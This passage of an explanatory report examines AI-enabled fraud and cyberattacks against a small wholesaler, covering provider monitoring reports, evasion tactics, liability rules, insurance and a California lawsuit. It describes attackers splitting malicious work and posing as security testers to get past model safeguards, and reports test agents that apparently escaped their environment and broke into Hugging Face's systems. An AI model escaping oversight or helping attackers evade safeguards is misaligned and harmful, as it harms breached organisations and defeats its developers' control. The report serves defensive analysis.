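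AISI's results allow a rough estimate of how much extra barriers might help. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, finishing in 30% of attempts would imply a success rate of about 96% per step. Doubling the number of steps would cut the chance of finishing to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. But an agent can try again, and in ten attempts it would still have a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. The thousands of failed actions at Hugging Face fit this pattern of repeated attempts. Barriers therefore help much more if a failed attempt sets off an alarm that somebody answers, including at weekends. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

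The break-in also provides some evidence that it helps to be able to replace keys and passwords quickly. When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, so those two were useless to anyone else who might have found them. An organisation cannot do this in a few days if it doesn't know where it uses a password.

Replacing an encryption algorithm takes much longer than replacing a key. An organisation chooses an algorithm expecting it to stay unbroken for as long as the data matter. If another party's AI found a better attack, the algorithm would become unsafe sooner for everyone using it, whether or not they used AI. An eavesdropper can also record encrypted messages now and read them once an attack exists. Suppose the wholesaler's contracts must stay confidential for ten years and replacing the encryption in its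 systems would take three. A contract sent just before the change would still need ten years of protection, so the old algorithm has to remain secure for 13 years from today. If a new result cut its expected life to eight years, the firm would have needed to start the replacement five years ago.

Patching statistics cannot show how likely such a result is, but preparing for one takes little effort. The wholesaler does not write its own encryption, so it can ask its suppliers whether an ordinary software update could replace the algorithm, and prefer products that allow this.

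## Provider reports: what monitoring of AI accounts catches

Patching, call-backs and security keys depend on the organisation under attack. An AI provider can sometimes act earlier, while an attacker is still using its model to prepare. Providers have stopped serious operations this way, including an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. But their reports rarely include how long the abuse had lasted or how many victims they warned, and providers cannot count the abuse they missed.

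### How providers find and stop abusers

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes five steps for dealing with abuse of the company's Claude models. Software, staff or outside partners flag suspicious activity. Investigators review what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, work out who is behind it. The company then bans the accounts and uses what it learned to improve its safeguards. Google lists similar measures for its Gemini models, including using classifiers, building protections into the model and disabling accounts.

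Outside leads can matter as much as classifiers. OpenAI began investigating a scam network in Cambodia after a tip from WhatsApp, where the scammers were talking to their targets, according to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes an earlier case in which someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. The address linked the account to an attack, which the prompts alone might not have done.

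A ban cuts the abuser off from one service. The provider can also warn the targets, pass technical details to the police and other companies, or go to court. In June 2026, Google took legal action against a Chinese cybercrime network that it accuses of using Gemini for scams, according to Ubergizmo's *Google Gemini AI Exploited In Massive International Cybercrime Scam* (2026).

### The espionage campaign of 2025

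Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

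The attackers built software that divided each intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

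Dividing up the work hid the purpose of each request but also produced many requests. At its peak, the software sent thousands of them at several operations per second, a rate no human user could match. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them and coordinated with the authorities. It notified affected organisations "as appropriate" but does not say how many of the 30 targets it warned. It also gives no date for the first misuse, so outsiders cannot work out how long detection took.

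The warnings probably mattered more to the breached organisations than the bans did, because an intruder who already has a working password can keep using it without Claude. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had passed its access to some networks to other teams.

Claude's output sometimes included passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A year later, some attackers seem to have overcome it. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts had found what they believe was the first intrusion with no human involvement at any stage.

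### What the reports count

Anthropic has since published two broader reports. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes individual cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The table compares what these and other reports show about scale and timing.

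| Report | What the provider stopped | Targets | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | One espionage campaign | About 30, a handful of them breached | Ten-day investigation after detection |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | 832 accounts, a subset of all bans | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | One scam network | Possibly hundreds of people | Not stated |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | One activist's attacks on European political organisations and others | 42, at least 14 of them breached | A month of activity on stolen access |
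| Anthropic, September 2026 | A Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50, at least three of them breached | Not stated |

The first three reports do not say how many victims were warned or how long it took to detect the misuse after it began. OpenAI does not say how many accounts it banned in Cambodia. It could not verify the scammers' claims that some victims had lost thousands of dollars.

The 832 accounts are the largest sample, but Anthropic chose them because it had enough detail to analyse them. About two-thirds (560) used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 54 used it to move through a network they had already entered. Anthropic rated 33% of the accounts from the first six months as medium risk or higher, and 56% of those from the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, as Anthropic concludes, but Anthropic may also have become better at spotting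 complex attacks, or such attacks may be more likely to leave enough detail for analysis.

The same data show AI-assisted phishing falling by 8.6%. This is weak evidence that phishers are giving up AI, because they can do without a monitored service more easily than other attackers can. Czybik and colleagues wrote effective phishing emails with small models on their own computers.

Google's most concrete figures are for attacks rather than bans. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Monitoring has not stopped this rise, though the rise might have been steeper without monitoring.

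Other companies can sometimes corroborate a provider's account. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group that broke into companies running guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests to malware. Microsoft's threat researchers had described the same method in July under the name CaptiveCrunch. This makes Anthropic's account of the attack more credible but does not show how long the group had been using Claude.

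### Whether providers act before the harm

Monitoring protects a target only if the provider acts before the attacker succeeds. Many intrusions now move too fast for an investigation that takes days. In one case from Anthropic's September report, criminals went from one stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes attackers who, in under six hours, took over a cloud resource and then used AI agents to plan, build and run a mass password-stealing campaign.

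Banning a group also doesn't stop it from using what the model has already produced. The Chinese-speaking group in the table had Claude search security products and network devices for new flaws around the clock. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. After Anthropic closed its accounts, the group could still use any that worked.

Providers have more time to catch slower operations. Anthropic removed an account behind roughly 70 fake news websites, which it traced to a French advertising agency. The sites had published almost 9,000 articles in about 20 languages, but few real readers had responded to them. Romance scams may also give providers time, since they can require weeks of conversation. The fraudulent invoice sent to the plumbing wholesaler would not, because a model could write it in seconds from one ordinary-looking request.

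Google also seems to have acted early in a case from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026). Criminals planned to use a zero-day exploit against many organisations at once. The exploit would have let anyone with a valid password bypass the second login step in a popular administration tool. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and believes this may have prevented the attack.

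But Google does not think the criminals used Gemini, so this success probably came more from its security research than from its monitoring of accounts. Google concluded that a model had helped write the exploit, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. A provider without a large security business might never have seen the code.

A provider can also be slow to notice abuse that involves no customer. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents only after the victim disclosed it.

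### How attackers get round monitoring

Attackers often ask AI models for the same things as other users. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, their most common uses of AI are research and troubleshooting. Some have asked about the structure of a large company's finance department or its relationships with outside firms. A salesperson or a job applicant could ask the same questions. If a model refuses an obviously malicious request, the attacker can split it into smaller ones. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-speaking users who sought step-by-step coding help after the model had blocked direct requests for malware.

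Attackers also steal access to AI models. Software normally connects to a commercial model with an API key, a code that works like a password and charges the use to its owner. According to Anthropic, an attacker with a stolen key can sell it, use computing for free and appear to be a legitimate customer. The activist in the table rotated several stolen keys to blend in with their owners' traffic. Other criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack more organisations. Cancelling a stolen key also interrupts service for its legitimate owner.

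Attackers can also open new accounts, so a ban may delay them by only a few minutes. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes automated systems that repeatedly register accounts and exploit free trials, as well as intermediaries that sell anonymous access to premium models.

Attackers can also spread their work across several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that more and more of the attackers the company banned appeared to do this. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that they may use different models at different stages. One provider might see someone research a target and another might see them draft the email, so neither would see enough to recognise a fraud.

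Attackers can run open-weight models themselves, without a provider. The fully automated attack that Otto describes used both leading commercial models and models the attackers ran. The system compared widely used software before and after each patch, inferred what the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. Even if every commercial provider had banned the group, it could have carried on with its own models, perhaps less effectively. Google bases its account on evidence including the attackers' code and victim data on one of their servers.

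Running a capable model takes expensive hardware, but attackers can steal access to that as well. SecurityBrief US reports that an intruder got into a victim's cloud account, switched on AI services and tried to get more graphics processors. Google could disable the activity because it ran on a cloud service, but could not have done so if it had run on the intruder's own computers.

### What criminal markets suggest

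Evidence from underground forums suggests that many offenders still rely on mainstream models. Security Affairs' *Google*, a news report on Google's findings from February 2026, describes strong demand on the forums for AI tools made for crime. But most offenders cannot build their own models, so they use established services such as Gemini. One product, Xanthorox, was advertised as a private AI built for malware and phishing, but it combined commercial and open-source tools.

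This is some reason to think that monitoring reaches many ordinary criminals. But an offender can avoid monitoring by downloading a model, which is much easier than building one. Providers may already have been unable to see the open-source parts of Xanthorox. Forum posts also show what people advertise and ask for, not which tools they use in successful attacks, and skilled attackers may have little reason to ask.

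Anthropic also found a fraud among the criminals' own suppliers that supports the same conclusion. A group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic login details. The scheme suggests that people wanted Claude enough to buy it from a dubious seller, though it doesn't show how many of them were criminals. None of this evidence shows what share of attackers use monitored models, and estimating the benefits of monitoring would require that figure.

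### Vetted access and voice-cloning checks

A provider can restrict its most dangerous capabilities to customers it has checked. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a powerful model for defensive work. In June 2026, Anthropic announced it was extending the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. OpenAI gave Hugging Face vetted access to its cyber-capable models after the break-in.

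The evidence so far is mildly encouraging. Anthropic's September report includes no cyberattacks that used its Fable or Mythos models, which have extra safeguards. One criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access to it. However, Anthropic can report only the misuse it found. The same group stole working API keys from an AI company's testing system, so each organisation that joins a vetted scheme adds another place where attackers might steal access.

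Restrictions hinder defenders outside the scheme, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help it analyse the break-in. The wholesaler would have little use for vetted access itself, but it would benefit if the maker of its ordering software used that access to find flaws before attackers did.

Voice-cloning companies face a different problem, because the danger in a request often comes from the speaker's lack of consent. A company could require the speaker to read out a new, randomly chosen sentence, then compare that recording with the sample. This would stop a fraudster who had only a recording of the chief executive's trade-fair talk, unless he used another cloning tool to produce the sentence. Requiring customers only to tick a box saying "I have permission" would stop almost nobody who intends to commit fraud.

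Companies could also block the cloning of well-known people's voices and keep records that link each clip to a paying customer. Blocking would do little to protect the wholesaler, because its chief executive is not famous. Records could help the police after a fraud, but only if someone had saved the call and could identify the service that made the voice. A fraudster who ran an open-weight cloning model would avoid all these checks.

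### Estimating how many attacks monitoring prevents

The share of attacks that bans prevent depends on four factors:

attacks prevented = *m* × *d* × *b* × *s*

Here *m* is the share of attackers who use monitored models, *d* is the chance that the provider detects one of them, *b* is the chance that the provider acts before the harm occurs, and *s* is the share of banned attackers who do not switch to another account or model. Each factor after *m* applies only to the attackers included in the previous one.

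Nobody has published reliable values for any of the four, so the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose that 70% of attackers use monitored models, the provider detects 30% of those, it acts in time in 40% of the cases it detects, and half of the banned attackers do not switch. Bans would then prevent 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.042, or 4.2% of attacks. The last column applies this to a firm that would otherwise face 50 attempts a year.

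| Illustrative case | *m* | *d* | *b* | *s* | Attacks prevented | Attempts left out of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting values | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4.2% | 47.9 |
| Detection doubles | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 8.4% | 45.8 |
| Detection doubles and the provider acts sooner | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 16.8% | 41.6 |
| Most attackers use open-weight models | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.8% | 49.1 |

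The factors multiply, so one low value limits the whole result. Even if the provider detected every abuser immediately, bans would prevent only 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of attacks in the first case, because the other attackers use unmonitored models or switch models when banned. Better classifiers alone cannot raise that limit, but cooperation between providers could if a ban by one made it harder to open an account with another.

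The averages also don't show which attackers get caught. Suppose half of the attackers are careless, and providers detect and ban 50% of them, after which 90% of those banned give up. The other half are careful, so providers ban only 10% of them, and only 10% of those banned give up. The overall detection rate is still 30%, but 77% of banned attackers now give up, so bans prevent 6.4% of attacks instead of 4.2%. About 98% of the prevented attacks would have come from careless attackers. If careful attackers do more damage, bans would reduce losses by less than they reduce attacks.

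The formula probably underestimates the total benefit of provider safeguards because it leaves out some effects. A model's refusal may stop an attack without any ban, and some people may never try because they expect the provider to catch them. Warnings and shared technical details can also protect targets even when the attacker switches. The public reports do not show how much these effects add.

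### Providers' interests and users' privacy

Providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel it found, rather than typical misuse. A long list of disrupted operations makes a company look vigilant, though it could equally mean its models attract a lot of abuse. By June 2026, Anthropic had also submitted draft papers for a share offering, so it had investors to consider.

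The reports can also promote the product. In its account of the espionage campaign, Anthropic argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also make it crucial for defence. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, OpenAI has said that people use ChatGPT to spot scams more often than to run them. Even if that is true, it does not show whether the help outweighs the harm, because one scammer can target hundreds of people.

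Anthropic's report that its own product did most of the work for foreign spies is more credible because it is embarrassing, though it also makes the product look capable. Providers could make their reports much more useful by publishing the median time from first misuse to a ban, the number of victims they warned and the share of cases in which the harm had already happened. An outside auditor could check these figures without publishing users' conversations.

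Better monitoring also means reading more of what users write. In the Cambodian case, OpenAI's investigators saw discussions of workers' debts, immigration status, apparent detention and attempts to escape. Some of the users may themselves have been trafficking victims. Investigators found evidence of serious crimes in these conversations, but reviewing them also exposed a lot of private material.

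Most reviews would probably involve innocent people, because honest users far outnumber those who misuse AI. Most fraud alarms on phone calls would be false for the same reason. If a provider had 100 million honest users and its software wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, 100,000 people would be flagged. Looking for patterns across many requests before a person reads any of them would be less intrusive. It would also suit cases like the espionage campaign, where the volume of activity was more revealing than any single request, but it would do little against a fraudster who needs only one email.

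### What a target can do with the information

Providers' reports often include indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and domain names that an attacker used. An organisation with a security team can search its records for these indicators and block them. But they may soon go out of date. The Russian group in Anthropic's report used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it.

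The descriptions of how attackers got in should stay useful for longer. Anthropic says none of the cyberattacks in its September report depended on an entirely new technique. Attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices, exposed services and phishing. Anthropic also says organisations that use AI should protect their API keys as carefully as their other important credentials and buy access only through authorised sellers. The wholesaler has no API keys, but it can check that its router and ordering site are up to date.

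The wholesaler may never hear directly from an AI provider whose customer attacked it. In one case, criminals broke into a software company and took data from about 200 of its business customers. An AI provider might warn the software company but not know who all those customers were. The wholesaler could ask the makers of its ordering and accounting software how quickly they would pass on such a warning and whom they would contact.

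If a warning did come, it might look just like an attack, with an unexpected email from an unfamiliar company saying something was urgently wrong and asking the recipient to act. The wholesaler should check it the same way it would check a request to change bank details, by finding the provider's contact details independently and asking whether the message is real.

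## Who should own these risks: surveys, loss rules and lawsuits

A warning from an AI provider is useful only if someone at the firm is responsible for acting on it. The best owner of a risk within an organisation is usually whoever runs the process under attack, such as the head of accounts for payments. Responsibility is harder to divide among organisations, because banks, software makers and AI providers can each prevent part of the harm. Most refund rules exclude companies the size of the plumbing wholesaler, so it would probably bear most payment losses itself.

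### Who governs AI and who worries about fraud

Lawyers and privacy staff are often responsible for AI governance. The IAPP, a professional body for privacy and AI governance, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries for its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. It found that 77% of their organisations were working on AI governance and about half of AI governance professionals belonged to ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. People who answer an IAPP survey are more likely than most to work in such teams, so both figures may be too high for organisations in general. A privacy lawyer can judge whether a chatbot may use customers' data, but rarely has the authority to change how the accounts department releases a payment.

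Security staff are also increasingly involved in AI governance. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security professionals, surveyed more than 3,800 people for its *State of Cybersecurity 2025*. Nearly half had helped to develop AI governance at their organisation, up from about a third a year earlier. But people who help write the rules for their employer's AI may not be responsible for dealing with attacks that use other people's AI.

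The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, a survey of about 800 leaders, found that chief executives were most concerned about cyber-enabled fraud, and security chiefs about ransomware. NIST's sample register assigns social engineering to the security chief, who may therefore be less worried about it than the chief executive is.

The same survey found that 73% of respondents, or someone in their network, had been victims of cyber-enabled fraud in the past year. Including people in respondents' networks makes the figure sound worse than it is. If each respondent considered themselves and ten contacts, and each of those 11 people had an 11% chance of being a victim, 72% of respondents would answer yes (1 − 0.89¹¹). The figure also doesn't show whose job it was to prevent the fraud.

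### Three possible owners inside the firm

An AI governance committee is better placed to warn others of a threat than to own the risk. It is likely to hear early that voice cloning has improved, but it usually does not control payments or software updates, and fraud losses do not come out of its budget.

The security chief can see attacks on the network and has the tools to respond, so is well placed to own the risks from stolen passwords and software flaws. The role is less suited to owning payment fraud, because the finance department would have to make the call-backs and explain the delays to suppliers.

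The finance head knows which payments are normal, can change the procedure, and has to explain a loss. But the same person wants invoices paid on time and may know little about voice cloning. The owner therefore needs information from whoever handles security, and someone else should test the control.

A register for the wholesaler could look like this:

| Threat | Owner | Control | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
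| An email asks for payment to a new account | Head of accounts | Ring the supplier on the number already on file and log the call | Each quarter, the outside accountant compares every changed account with the call log |
| A fake login page collects a password | Office manager | Security keys for email and banking, with no password-only login | Twice a year, the contractor tries to log in with a password alone |
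| A caller with the chief executive's voice wants an urgent transfer | Chief executive | Two named people may check any payment, and nobody may overrule them | Once a year, he makes an unannounced urgent request, and the accountant records whether staff hold it |
| An attacker exploits a flaw in the ordering website | Head of sales | Install fixes for flaws that attackers are known to use within three days | Each month, the office manager compares release dates with installation dates |

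The chief executive owns the third risk because the fraud relies on his authority, and only he can promise that staff won't be punished for refusing him. The head of sales owns the fourth because she loses orders when the website goes down and can pay the contractor for an extra visit. The contractor installs the updates but would be a poor owner because he cannot approve his own overtime.

A firm with a finance director and a security chief would use different names, but each row should still have one owner. If the finance and security teams own a risk jointly, each can reasonably assume the other has made the call-back rule work. Owners also need deputies, because an urgent request may well come while the head of accounts is on holiday.

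### The least-cost avoider

A register sets out who acts inside the firm, but not who should pay when a fraud succeeds. A useful idea from law and economics is the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed it in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If the law makes that party bear the loss, the party has a reason to take the precaution, and everyone else avoids paying for a more expensive one.

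Suppose that 1,000 firms like the wholesaler would together suffer 100 payment frauds a year at $50,000 each. Call-backs cost each firm $960 a year, as in the earlier example, and stop 80% of these frauds. The firms' banks could instead spend $300,000 a year on checks that stop half of them. If the two controls work independently, the annual costs are:

| Who acts | Cost of checks | Remaining fraud losses | Total |
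| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | $0 | $5.00 million | $5.00 million |
| Banks only | $0.30 million | $2.50 million | $2.80 million |
| Firms only | $0.96 million | $1.00 million | $1.96 million |
| Both | $1.26 million | $0.50 million | $1.76 million |

The total is lowest when both the banks and the firms act, even though the banks look like the least-cost avoider. Acting alone, the banks prevent a dollar of fraud for 12 cents and the firms for 24 cents. If banks had to refund every loss, the firms could save money by dropping their call-backs, and the total would rise to $2.80 million. If firms bore every loss, the banks would have little reason to run their checks, and the total would be $1.96 million.

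These numbers are illustrative, and real costs are harder to find. But the example shows why a good rule might split the loss, or refund victims only if they took reasonable care.

### Britain's refund rule

Since October 2024, UK banks and payment firms have had to refund many customers tricked by fraudsters into making a bank transfer. This crime is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud because the customer authorises the payment. The sending bank normally refunds the customer within five business days, and the receiving bank covers half of the refund.

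Making the receiving bank pay was the bigger change. That bank had seldom borne any of the loss, although it can see when a new account receives a large sum from a stranger and sends it on within the hour.

The rule covers individuals, small charities and microenterprises, which are businesses with fewer than ten employees and a low turnover. The wholesaler has sixty employees, so it is not covered. The rule applies to transfers between UK accounts, up to £85,000 per claim, but not to payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges. Banks can deduct up to £100 and can refuse claims from customers who did not take enough care, unless the customer was vulnerable.

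The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) introduced the rule and commissioned a study of its first year. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the average monthly value of this fraud was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Banks' other costs, such as fraud prevention and claims handling, rose by between £44 million and £56 million a year, leaving a net annual benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

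That estimate depends on what else is counted. Frontier Economics add £18 million for falls in scams that are slow to surface and that victims have not yet reported. But losses on international transfers also rose by £39 million, and fraudsters may have moved there because the rule does not cover them. If the rule caused all of that increase, the net result would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. But fraud might have grown without the rule, which would make the true benefit larger.

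The rule applied to every bank at once, so there is no group of unaffected banks for comparison. The best evidence that it caused the fall is that the banks with most to lose improved most. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut them by at most 23%. Part of this pattern could appear without any rule, because a bank that has an unusually bad year will often do better the next. But the size of the falls, together with banks' own accounts of why they tightened their checks, makes it likely that the rule had an effect.

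Other figures seem to conflict with this. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association, shows that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports another rise of 22% in the first half of 2026. Frontier Economics attribute the 2025 rise to timing, because they date each scam by when it happened, while UK Finance dates it by when the bank closed the case. Investment scams, which can take many months to come to light, made up about two-thirds of the increase. However, losses from purchase scams, where the goods never arrive, also rose by 20%, and victims usually notice those sooner. Late reporting may therefore not explain the whole rise, and some of the early improvement may have faded.

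Victims do get more of their money back. Banks refunded 65% of all confirmed losses, up from 54%. The PSR (2026) reports 88% for the first 18 months because it counts only claims that qualify. Banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, which is some evidence against the common objection that refunds make people careless. It is not a strong test, because banks told Frontier Economics that the standard of care was hard to apply, and only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the rule existed, so it could not have made the rest careless.

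### What businesses get back

Businesses recover much less than individuals, particularly from the two frauds that threaten the wholesaler. These are UK Finance's figures for 2025:

| Type of loss | Lost | Returned | Share returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All APP fraud, personal accounts | £500.8 million | £319.7 million | 64% |
| All APP fraud, business and other non-personal accounts | £75.6 million | £34.6 million | 46% |
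| Fake invoices and changed bank details, non-personal accounts | £28.0 million | £10.6 million | 38% |
| Impersonation of a chief executive or other senior official, non-personal accounts | £4.8 million | £1.1 million | 23% |

"Returned" money includes both refunds and money that banks recovered from the fraudster's account. The non-personal figures include some microenterprises that the rule protects, so a company it doesn't protect may get back less than these averages.

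Chief executive fraud is also rarer than its publicity suggests. Banks recorded 171 cases on non-personal accounts in 2025, down from 382 in 2023, even though voice cloning improved over that period. Better payment checks may have helped. But a few large cases could greatly change the total loss. Arup's loss of roughly £20 million in Hong Kong was more than three times what UK Finance recorded for this type of fraud in all of 2025.

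Extending refunds to all businesses would have cost banks at most about £41 million in 2025, the difference between what non-personal accounts lost and what they got back. A cap or an exclusion for overseas payments would lower the cost. The cost could be higher if firms dropped their own checks. This is a more serious worry for companies than for consumers because companies can run a formal call-back procedure. Refunding only firms that made and logged the call would address much of that worry.

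### Singapore, Australia and the European Union

In June 2026, Seers reported for Reuters that Britain was still the only country to require refunds for APP fraud. Other governments have limited compensation to cases where a company failed to do something specific, or to a narrower kind of scam.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, assigns losses in a fixed order. If a bank failed in one of its listed duties, such as sending real-time payment alerts, it bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but a telecoms company failed in its own, such as blocking texts from unauthorised senders, the telecoms company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

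This gives each company a clear list to follow, which an investigator can check. It also covers telecoms companies, unlike Britain's refund rule. But the framework covers phishing that leads to payments the customer did not authorise, for instance when a fake website collects a password. It does not cover transfers that a bookkeeper makes herself, or company accounts, since it protects only individuals and sole traders.

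Australia passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It requires companies in sectors that the government designates to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. The first sectors due to be designated were banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms such as social media. Companies that break their duties can be fined more than A$50 million, and victims can seek compensation from them. The "reasonable steps" standard can adapt to new kinds of fraud more easily than Singapore's list can, but victims may find it harder to show that a company fell short.

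The Australian law protects small businesses with fewer than 100 employees and a turnover below A$10 million. The wholesaler meets the first condition but would fail the second if it sold more than about A$167,000 of parts per employee, which a wholesaler could easily do.

Under new payment rules that EU negotiators agreed in November 2025, a bank has to refund customers tricked by someone posing as the bank, and can also be liable if it lacks proper fraud controls. An online platform that leaves fraudulent content up after a warning can be liable to the bank for the refund. The refund for bank impersonation does not cover a customer tricked by someone posing as their boss. A separate EU law helps the wholesaler more. Since October 2025, it has required banks in the euro area to offer payee-name checks, including to businesses, and a bank can be liable if a payment goes astray because it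 failed to do so.

| Scheme | Who may have to pay | Would a 60-person company get its money back after a fake invoice? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK | Sending and receiving banks, half each | No, it is too large |
| Singapore | The bank, then the telecoms company | No, it is a company and it authorised the payment |
| Australia | Any designated company that broke its duties | Possibly, if its turnover is low enough |
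| EU | The bank, with a possible claim against a platform | Usually not, unless the bank failed in a duty such as the name check |

Larger companies can be treated differently because they can afford accountants, negotiate with their banks and buy insurance. These reasons are much weaker for a firm with three people in accounts than for an investment bank, but a headcount limit of ten puts both in the same group.

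### What insurance adds

Insurance could fill part of this gap, but how much depends on how the policy defines the fraud. Many crime policies have a high limit for hacking and a much lower one for payments that an employee was tricked into making. In *Mississippi Silicon Holdings v. Axis Insurance* (2021), a US manufacturer paid about $1 million into a fraudster's account after emails in a supplier's name gave new bank details. Its policy covered up to $1 million for computer transfer fraud but only $100,000 for social engineering. A federal appeals court held that the lower limit applied because employees had knowingly authorised the payments.

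Some policies also require the firm to verify changed bank details by phone. This gives the firm a good reason to have a call-back rule, but it can mean the policy covers much less than it appears to. In the earlier example of urgent, secret requests from someone senior, 62% of attempted frauds succeeded, 60% because nobody rang and 2% despite the call. If the insurer pays only when someone made the call, it can reject claims for about 97% of the successful frauds (60 ÷ 62).

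Insurers have applied a similar idea to software flaws. Chubb, a large insurer, has offered terms that give full cover for 45 days after a flaw is published, then shift more of the loss to a customer who has not patched it. Verizon's median of 43 days for a full fix is just inside that period.

The wholesaler should therefore ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers a payment that an employee approved, up to what limit, and what the firm must do first. Insurance spreads a loss but does not necessarily prevent it, and the insurer has no control over the bank that received the money or the company whose AI was involved.

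### California's case against OpenAI

Making AI providers pay is a newer idea. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

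The state also alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models while assuring the public that it kept tests under strict control. It says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these.

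The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, repayment of money wrongly obtained, and the surrender of any profits from the violations.

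Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the reply OpenAI gave to CNBC. OpenAI says it has published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it will keep working with the attorney general's office.

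No court has ruled on these claims. The state's main claim is about what OpenAI should have done before the attack, but OpenAI's reply mostly describes what it did afterwards. The point about other laboratories could help either side, because it suggests both that OpenAI was not unusually careless and that it had reason to expect such behaviour. The two sides also differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack, which may matter. The state says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company found out only after Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's timeline gives an internal alert as the first sign, though that alert also came after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

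The penalties could be small. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each and held both defendants liable, the total would be 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted a violation for each person OpenAI misled. Court orders on how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than the fines would.

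This is a relatively easy case for provider liability. OpenAI built the agents, ran them and chose the test environment, so it was clearly the least-cost avoider for an escape. In a cloned-voice fraud, the provider's customer commits the fraud, possibly with an open-weight model that the developer cannot monitor. The wholesaler would therefore learn little from a ruling against OpenAI about whether it could recover a fraudulent payment from the maker of a voice cloner.

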